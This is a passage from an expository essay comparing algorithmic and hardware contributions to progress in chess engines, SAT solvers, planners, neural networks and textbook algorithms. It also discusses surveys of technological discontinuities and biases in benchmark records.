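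Hippke revised this estimate to 1997 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measurements of how fast Stockfish itself ran on old processors. The new date is about nine years before ordinary programs on home computers reached Kasparov's level. He considers it closer to reality than his first estimate.

The revised date is still rough. Hippke lists a speed of 6,200 positions a second for a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995. That machine would examine 1.1 million positions in three minutes, the time per move in the Deep Blue match. Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,205 in his tests when it examined that many, which would put the date before 1997. But he took his starting rating from a list of games between programs, which may not match the scale for human players, and he left memory at a modern size. He also allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years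 before 2000.

Better methods help less on very slow machines. Hippke found that Stockfish's advantage was smaller on machines from the era of the 386 processor. Halving the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine per move lowered its rating by only 14 points when it started from 17 million positions, but by 335 points when it started from 8,500. Neural programs depend even more on the machine. Hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero would reach about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, a level Stockfish 8 could reach with half the computing. Very old machines may not be able to run Leela's network.

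Neural programs also make equal hardware hard to define. Leela runs best on GPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so any single machine favours one of them. *Chess AI* (2021) uses the hardware at a leading computer tournament as its standard of fairness. On that hardware, Stockfish examined more than 1,000 positions for each one Leela examined. By that standard, the study's own experiments gave Leela 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish.

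Hippke also ran an old program on a new machine. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), he reports that Rebel 6, from a series that had won a world championship in 1992, lost all 1,000 games against a then-current version of Stockfish. The result was too one-sided to show how far behind Rebel was, so he compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one.

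Over those eight years, good desktop processors became eight times as fast at running Stockfish, counting all their cores. An eightfold speedup of Stockfish 3 closed 189 points of the gap. The full gap was 379 points on CCRL's rating list but 631 in the Stockfish project's own tests, so hardware could explain 50% or 30% of the progress, depending on which figure is used. If progress is counted in doublings, three came from hardware and five from methods, which makes hardware's share 38%. Hippke tested only short games, in which programs had 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give a different result.

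Statistical studies can attribute much more of the progress to hardware. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling, and differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. They attribute the remaining 12% to other factors, such as algorithmic improvements that did not depend on computing power. But newer programs usually had both faster machines and better methods, so a comparison based on computing power could attribute much of the gain from better methods to hardware. Hippke changed the program and the amount of computing separately, so his results do not conflict with the 88% figure.

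### Christiano's two matches

The AI researcher Paul Christiano prompted Hippke's later tests. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he offered up to $10,000 for an experiment with an old and a new program. It would measure how little computing power the new program needed to beat the old one running on the old machine, and how much the old program needed to beat the new one running on the new machine. As an illustration, he suggested that the new program might need only 1% of the old machine's computing power, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new machine's.

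The answers can differ this much because programmers design for the machines they have. A match on the old machine measures progress at the level of play the old program was built for, while a match on the new machine also reflects programmers' work to take advantage of larger computers. Christiano pointed out that a match on the old machine can also understate progress, since programmers stop improving programs for small computers once they have larger ones.

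A made-up example shows how the difference arises. Suppose that on the old machine the old program is rated 2,400 and the new one 2,720, and that the new program loses 80 points each time its computing is halved. It can then match the old program with a sixteenth of the computing. On a machine 32 times as fast, the old program reaches 2,800 and the new one 3,000. If the old program now gains only 20 points from each further doubling, it needs ten more doublings, or 1,024 times as much computing, to catch up. The new program's advantage is therefore equivalent to a factor of 16 in computing at a rating of 2,400 and 1,024 at a rating of 3,000, even though its lead has shrunk from 320 points to 200.

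Christiano found the same pattern when he used data from Hippke to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the 1995 world champion program. With Stockfish's methods, a team could have won the 1995 championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old methods, it could have won on well under a thousandth. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 level of play, but methods mattered more for reaching the 2015 level, because extra computing could hardly have brought the old programs that far.

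Two informal matches support the second half of this conclusion. In the forum discussion *The future of computer chess*, syzygy (2025) describes a test of Fruit 2.1, from 2005, against the 2020 version of Stockfish that did not yet have a neural network. Both ran on one core of the same machine. Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time and still lost heavily. If single-core speed grows 20% a year, a 1,000-fold speedup takes about 38 years.

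Joe Dog Software's *Is Hardware Outpacing Software Or Is It The Other Way Around?* describes a chess match that tested two strong players' claim that faster computers were the only real source of progress in the previous decade. Komodo 8, running on a smartphone, played a leading program from 2006 running on a computer 50 times as fast. Komodo won 5–1. Six games are too few to measure how much stronger it was, but the result is strong evidence against the claim.

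A commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that such matches miss the main way hardware helped modern programs, which was by making their training possible. The Go program KataGo can play at a strong amateur level on one processor core with only one playout per move, and older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. But nobody could have trained KataGo's network on the computers of twenty years ago. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books and other stored knowledge if producing them took more computing than was available to the old programmers. Applying that rule to neural programs would exclude most recent progress in Go.

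Adamczewski's *The relative importance of hardware and software progress* (2022), which *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* cites, also examines how much software and hardware each contributed to progress in chess. Christiano's comparison shows that any single percentage for either contribution has to specify the level of play it applies to.

### Why have methods and machines improved at similar rates?

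When Grace was about to publish her survey, the economist Robin Hanson asked why algorithms and hardware seemed to improve at roughly the same rate. Large companies develop hardware through closely coordinated research, while many small groups develop algorithms, mostly for their own problems, and copy each other's ideas. It isn't obvious why such different processes would produce similar rates of improvement.

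The table compares progress from methods with progress from hardware in fields where both have a rough estimate. The last column shows the number of doublings from methods divided by the number from hardware.

| Task | Speedup from methods | Speedup from hardware | Ratio of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 15-puzzle, 1985–2002 | 2,000 | 2,600 | 1.0 |
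| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Training for image recognition, 2012–2019 | 44 | 11 | 1.6 |
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2021 | 32 | 8 | 1.7 |
| Road routes, 2004–2011 | 2 million | 4 | 10 |

Five of the six ratios are between one half and two, which fits Hanson's observation. The sixth, for road routing, is far outside that range because of preprocessing.

The similarity between the gains from methods and the gains from hardware may partly reflect which fields people study. According to Hernandez and Brown, Grace considered her estimates optimistic because fast progress attracts attention, problems with good measures of progress probably improve faster, and authors may have an interest in reporting large gains. AI Impacts reports that the physics simulations in her survey were selected after the fact because software had made them faster. In Sherry and Thompson's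 broader sample, around half of the problems had barely improved. Such selection can explain why the well-known fields have large gains from methods, but it explains less well why those gains are close to the gains from hardware rather than much larger.

The choice of problems may also affect how smooth progress looks. A commenter told Christiano that chess has a long, consistent record because no single breakthrough ever solved it, and that on some other problems one paper had cut the necessary computing by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases among problems people already cared about, because researchers usually found the breakthrough before the problem became important. Neither listed cases, so the exchange doesn't show how many sudden speedups a survey of popular benchmarks would miss.

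### Ideas that have to wait for larger machines

Hanson suspected that better hardware leads to better algorithms. Researchers may know of better methods that are impractical on small machines and adopt them as machines become more powerful. Knuth's preprocessor and the large pattern databases for the 15-puzzle are small examples. The newest linear programming methods need GPUs to beat the best older codes, and the Transformer's advantage over earlier networks appears to grow with training compute.

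Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a simple formula for an extreme version of this idea. Researchers usually assume that the capability of an AI system, C, is the product of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T:

C = A × T

The alternative formula is

C = min(A, T) × T

so better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. Suppose T is 10. Improving A from 1 to 10 raises C from 10 to 100, but improving it further to 1,000 has no effect. If T then grows to 100, C rises to 10,000. Ten times as much compute has produced a hundredfold gain, because the better algorithms were already waiting.

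A researcher who assumed the usual formula would estimate A as C/T. When the larger machine arrived, this estimate would rise from 10 to 100, as if algorithms had become ten times better, even though nobody had invented anything new. As long as unused ideas remain, C/T equals T, so measured algorithmic progress grows exactly as fast as computing. This would completely resolve Hanson's puzzle. It would also make inventions hard to date from performance data, because a sudden advance in algorithms would appear as a gradual gain over years of hardware growth.

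Experiments with old machines show that new ideas in SAT and chess did not all have to wait for better hardware. On the 1999 computer, the new SAT solvers solved 94 instances on average, compared with 53 for the old ones. Stockfish 8 would have been about ten years ahead of its time on the home computers of the 1990s. Many later methods would therefore have been useful on old machines if anyone had known about them.

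### Cheaper experiments and the direction of research

Faster computers may have helped researchers discover those methods. A solver developer with a faster machine can test more ideas in a week, even if the idea that succeeds would also have worked on the old machine. Stockfish's developers, for example, test each change in thousands of short games. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. They describe an attempt to measure how easily AI companies can replace experimental compute with more researchers, but its results were inconclusive.

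Cheaper experiments do not account for every large gain, since the jump in CPLEX 6.5 came mostly from research that had already been published.

Hanson's explanation can be tested against later data. Single processor cores have improved more slowly since about 2004, while parallel hardware has continued to improve quickly. If better hardware leads to better algorithms, progress should have slowed for methods that run on one core but not for parallel methods. Neural-network training, which is parallel, has improved quickly, as predicted. The evidence on single-core methods is mixed. SAT solvers made their largest gains before 2009 but sped up again in 2019 and 2020, and progress in single-processor chess programs showed no clear slowdown up to 2021. However, developers can run thousands of single-core tests in parallel, so the number of experiments they can run may have kept growing even while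 each core improved slowly. A prediction based on the computing available for research, rather than on the speed of the finished program, would be a better test.

Researchers may also choose ideas to suit the machines they expect to use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this as another reason why algorithmic progress in AI has favoured large training runs. While compute was growing quickly, developers had little incentive to look for methods they could not yet run and so could not test. A commenter on *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* likewise says that Stockfish's developers test at a few million positions per move and that nobody optimises the program for much less. MapleSAT's poor result on the 1999 computer could have a similar cause. This explains why new programs suit new machines, but not why the rates match in smaller fields. Chipmakers don't adjust their plans to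 the needs of SAT solvers, although they do design chips for neural networks.

If computing power stopped growing, the effect on progress in methods would depend on which explanation is right. If most good ideas become useful only on larger machines, that progress would eventually stop as well. In that case, Cunningham and colleagues point out, even a leap in algorithms from automated AI research would bring limited gains until developers had more compute. If developers have instead been choosing ideas to suit growing machines, they could turn to methods that make better use of a fixed amount of compute.

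The NanoGPT speedrun shows that large gains are possible on fixed hardware. But most of the improvement came from ideas first developed outside the speedrun, many of them by researchers whose computing resources were still growing.

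## How complete and how typical is the historical record?

Planning, SAT, integer programming, chess and neural networks are not typical of algorithms in general. In the broadest survey so far, about half of the problems saw little or no improvement, and the average problem had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. The records of the well-known fields also have gaps that exaggerate some jumps and hide others.

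### Progress on 113 textbook problems

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) chose problems by their importance, whether or not anyone had noticed fast progress on them. Sherry and Thompson compared the courses of 20 leading computer science departments, picked 11 subfields that most of the departments taught, and took one widely used textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s. They counted a problem as a "family" if a textbook author considered it important enough to discuss and at least one research paper had addressed it. They found 113 families in 57 textbooks and used 1,137 papers to trace the history of their algorithms.

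A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case number of steps as a function of the input size n. One family of algorithms finds the consecutive stretch of a list that has the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, 2, −1, 6, the answer is the last four numbers, which add up to 11. The first method, from 1977, added up every possible stretch from scratch, which takes about n³ steps. Within two years, better methods reduced this to n² and then n log n steps. Kadane's method of 1982 takes only n steps. It goes through the list once, keeping a running sum that it resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative.

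Sherry and Thompson turned such histories into yearly rates with the formula

yearly improvement = (steps of the first algorithm ÷ steps of the best algorithm)^(1/t) − 1

where t is the number of years. For a list of a million numbers, going from n³ to n steps is a trillionfold gain. Spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, that is 93% a year, although all of it came in the first five. The same discoveries are worth much less on short lists. The table compares this example with the survey's results for all families whose rates Sherry and Thompson could calculate.

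| Input size n | List example, per year | Median family, per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 93% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 168% | 28% | 43% |

The often-quoted range of 30% to 43% applies to inputs of a million to a billion items. The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware, measured by SPECint scores from 1978 to 2017, only when inputs reach about a trillion items.

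Fourteen percent of the families improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of these gains came from replacing an exponential-time algorithm with one whose number of steps grows as a power of the input size, n. One such problem is arranging items in a search tree so that the most frequently wanted ones are quickest to find. The obvious method takes exponential time, but in 1971 Knuth reduced it to n³ steps, and Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n. No plausible improvement in hardware could have done as much for large inputs.

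Such events are rare. The 113 families had 163 improvements in total. In the 1970s, 34% of the families known at the time improved, but the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson estimated how often families move to a faster class of running time. A problem whose best algorithm took n³ steps had a 1.55% chance per year of getting one that took n², or about once in 65 years. The chance of going from n² to n was 0.5% per year, or once in 200 years.

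### Why running-time formulas make progress look abrupt

Sherry and Thompson conclude that algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps while hardware improves smoothly. Grace's 2013 survey found that algorithmic progress is fairly smooth from year to year, but the two surveys measure different things. Sherry and Thompson compare running-time formulas, which leave out better code and constant-factor gains, so only large steps show up. A method that is five times faster at every input size, for example, counts as no progress. A SAT solver or a planner combines many algorithms, so sudden gains in single components can add up to much smoother progress overall.

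The formulas also make it hard to count jumps using the threshold of three times the median gain. For a list of a million numbers, the three improvements were by factors of 1 million, 50,000 and 20. Even the millionfold step misses the threshold, because the median step was also very large. A family with only one improvement can't have a jump, because that improvement is its own median.

Ignoring constant factors could have inflated the gains if algorithms that scale better usually do more work per step. Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 matrix-multiplication algorithm is a famous example, with a constant so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. To check for this bias, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full step counts, including constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families and found almost the same gains as before. They caution that the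 most complicated algorithms, which probably have the largest constants, were also the hardest to reconstruct.

More important here, Sherry and Thompson count the gain as zero when a new method cuts the steps from 2^(2n) to 2^n, because a large input remains out of reach either way. By this rule, three decades of progress in SAT solving would count as zero, since the best solvers still take exponential time in the worst case. The survey also leaves out parallel algorithms, savings in memory and methods that give approximate answers. Memory use seems to have improved even less than speed. In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Rome and colleagues found minimal progress in memory use for 80% of the problems.

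### Problems with nothing left to gain

Progress on a problem can stop because researchers neglect it, because it is too hard, or because the best known algorithm is already as good as possible. Mathematicians can show the last of these with a lower bound, a proof that every algorithm needs at least a certain number of steps. For example, three items to be sorted can be in six different orders. Comparing two items has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and any method that sorts by comparing pairs needs at least three comparisons in the worst case. The same argument for n items gives a minimum of about n log n comparisons, which existing methods achieve.

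Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, collected lower-bound proofs because Sherry and Thompson had found that progress was slowing down. About half of the problems have algorithms that match their lower bound, and Liu suggests that progress may have slowed partly because so many algorithms are already optimal. Some of these problems improved repeatedly first. The maximum subarray family, for example, improved three times before it reached Kadane's method, which is optimal because any method has to read all n numbers.

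The survey's average rate of jumps across all the families understates the rate to expect for problems that are still open, because it includes many families for which a further improvement of this kind is impossible. Problems with an optimal formula may still be solved faster with better code, or with methods that do well on the instances people actually have.

### How much do approximate answers help?

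Many of the programs in the well-known fields aren't guaranteed to find a perfect answer. FF's plans may be longer than necessary, and a neural network's output is always an approximation. A survey restricted to exact algorithms could therefore miss much of the relevant progress. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* fills part of this gap by examining 118 problems and 332 approximation algorithms.

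Only about a fifth of the problems had benefited significantly from approximation algorithms. For most of the rest, researchers had found none that was relevant, often because the answer is yes or no and can't be approximated. When the study converted the gains into yearly rates, 85% to 90% of the problems showed no noticeable speedup over the best exact algorithm. Changing the input size or the permitted error made little difference to that share.

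When approximation helped, the gains could be enormous, and moderate gains were rare. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Solving one instance with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 processor-years, whereas a method whose steps grow as n³ guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Between a quarter and a third of the problems thought to require more than polynomial time have an approximate method that runs in polynomial time. Approximation also raises the share of problems solvable in about n steps from 35% to 43%.

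These figures probably understate what inexact methods achieve in practice. The study includes an algorithm only if someone has analysed both its running time and its maximum error, which nobody has done for a chess program's evaluation network or for most planning heuristics. The study does show that accepting a small error with a proven limit doesn't generally produce sudden speedups.

### Breaks in the history of technology

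The broadest attempt to count sudden progress covers ships, bridges and explosives as well as software. The research group AI Impacts (2019) measures a break, or discontinuity, in years of earlier progress:

size of break = gain since the last record ÷ earlier gain per year − years since the last record

Suppose a record has been rising by 2 units a year and a new machine raises it by 50 units after five years. That gain would normally have taken 25 years, so the record is now 20 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts calls a break like this substantial if it is at least 10 years ahead of trend and large if it is at least 100. It calls a break robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend, because a short or noisy series can show a big break by chance.

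Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events produced large, robust breaks in trends, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The summary table from AI Impacts (2015), last updated in 2021, shows such breaks in 12 of 38 trends (32%). On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of such a break, and these breaks accounted for 14% of all progress.

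The 32% is only a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for technologies likely to show breaks. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching online for abrupt graphs. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big breaks in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those held up under closer inspection, as its author assumes for comparison, the share would be 8%.

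Neither percentage can serve as a base rate for jumps in algorithms, because the speedup needed to count as a jump depends on how fast the field was already improving. Grace's 2013 survey found that some integer-programming methods had roughly doubled in speed every year. At that rate, a jump of 100 years' progress would be a speedup of about 10³⁰. The tenfold gain of CPLEX 6.5 would equal just over three years of progress, before subtracting the time since the previous release, so it wouldn't count as substantial. FF can't be measured this way because the Planner Museum's series starts only two years before it.

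At the survey's rough rate of 0.1% a year, ten algorithm records of 25 years each would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing even one century-sized break, so the absence of such breaks proves little. The modern yearly rate may be higher, since most of the breaks happened after 1800 and some of the trends go back thousands of years. The survey included only two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no substantial break in either. The image-recognition trend before AlexNet was just two years long.

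Its evidence on where breaks occur is more useful. The 16 trends for features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged two large breaks each, while the six that measured how well a product did its main job had none. Solving speed on a broad benchmark is more like the second group. Breaks also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose pace changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a break. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

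Some sudden jumps happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aircraft became faster little by little, but they could not set a transatlantic speed record until they had enough range to cross the ocean. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Time limits in solver tests can also make gradual progress show up as a sudden jump.

### Which fields and problems get into the record?

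People usually study a field's progress after it has improved, which makes fast progress look more common, and jumps look larger and more frequent, than they are across all problems. To reduce this bias, Grace recommended relying on tests planned before anyone knew the results and on problems singled out early. In her own data, solvers improved much faster on SAT instances chosen afterwards to illustrate progress than on those used in competitions.

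Selection can also hide jumps, since a problem that one discovery makes easy may never build up a long record. Grace raised a similar concern about individual SAT instances, because competition organisers may keep the ones they expect to remain usefully difficult. Comparing only the instances that recur between competitions could then omit those that had just become trivial, which would make jumps look smaller and rarer.

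The choice of instances in a modern test set can also bias the results. Hard instances exaggerate the first big improvement, as they did for FF, and easy ones hide recent jumps, as in the 2002 SAT set. The Planner Museum also omits all domains introduced in 2023, because the collection of rescaled instances did not include them. The final step therefore doesn't reflect any special strength of the 2023 planners on those domains.

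### Lost and broken programs

Finding old solvers was harder than Biere and colleagues had imagined when they began in 2019. Most still had web pages, but the links to the code no longer worked, and some pages had disappeared. Early SAT competitions did not require entrants to publish their source code or a runnable program. The organisers had kept no copy even of abcdSAT, the 2015 winner, so its developer had to supply one. BerkMin's and Chaff's developers also helped to recover their solvers.

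Lequen and colleagues had the same difficulty with planning competitions held before 2008. They obtained MIPS, Fast Diagonally Downward and SimPlanner from their original authors but had to leave out other planners whose code they could not get. For 1998, they included all three planners they could get.

When programs are missing from the record, progress usually appears to come in fewer, larger jumps, because two gains merge into one. If a lost planner from 1998 or 1999 could have solved 150 of the Planner Museum's instances, FF's gain would be a factor of 3.6 instead of 12.8. But if the lost program had itself been a breakthrough, its jump would be missing from the record or would be dated too late and credited to another program.

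Old programs that survive but give wrong answers cause the opposite error. The time-leap experiment of Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran old solvers without repairing them, and Biere and colleagues call it "bogus" for this reason. Chaff and GRASP both reported that one formula was solvable when it has no solution, and Chaff did so within a tenth of a second, without making any guesses. Biere and colleagues found other contradictory answers on both the old and the new machine, and argue that correcting them makes the new solvers on old hardware look much better than the published totals suggest. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider promised to deal with the problem in an extended version. Until someone recalculates the results, their estimate of the gain from better methods is probably too low.

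### Tuning to known tests

When developers tune programs on past competition instances, improvements can look larger than they are. Tuning can also create a false jump when a benchmark became public, because only later programs could be tuned on it.

Grace looked for this effect in SAT by comparing progress on repeated instances with progress on randomly generated ones, which change every year and can't be memorised. She reported that solvers had improved more on the random instances and concluded that tuning was probably not a big factor. Her figures show this greater improvement only for the harder random instances. Solvers improved more slowly on the easier ones than on the repeated instances.

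Biere and colleagues compared how long each pair of solvers took on 2,000 instances and grouped solvers with similar results. The solvers formed three main groups, divided at the introduction of preprocessing and at 2016, when solvers began using separate phases for formulas with and without solutions. The number of instances solved also jumped at both points. Shared new techniques explain this pattern better than gradual tuning to each year's instances, although tuning may still have enlarged the jumps.

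### Results that outsiders never see

Progress in commercial solvers is harder to track than progress in public code, largely because a vendor can use its licence to stop customers from publishing test results, or can withdraw from an independent comparison. Suppose the leading solver takes 100 seconds and its best rival takes 200. If the leader withdraws, the best time on the public record goes back to 200 seconds. When the rival later reaches 80 seconds, it appears to make a 2.5-fold jump, although it is only 1.25 times as fast as the solver that left. Withdrawals can therefore make jumps look larger and more frequent. But if the leader never returns, the record omits any jump it makes afterwards. Vendors' own figures only partly fill the gap, since the vendors choose the tests.

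Methods that AI developers don't publish mostly make progress look more sudden to outsiders. If a developer finds four improvements over two years, each worth a factor of 1.5, and releases one model that uses them all, the public sees a single fivefold gain. Estimates based on the performance of many models include such gains but don't identify their causes. Outside experiments that remove one component at a time can't test unpublished components, so they may miss large innovations and make jumps look rarer than they are.

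Omitting failed ideas from the record doesn't change the number of past jumps, but it makes a promising idea seem more likely to produce one than it is. Competition records include some failures, because organisers publish losing entries' results, but they rarely include versions that developers rejected before entering. Choosing the best of many attempts also exaggerates its lead. If 40 equally good solvers enter a competition and the choice of instances shifts the number each one solves by about five in either direction, the winner will finish around 11 instances above its true level. Testing it on new instances would remove most of that false gain.
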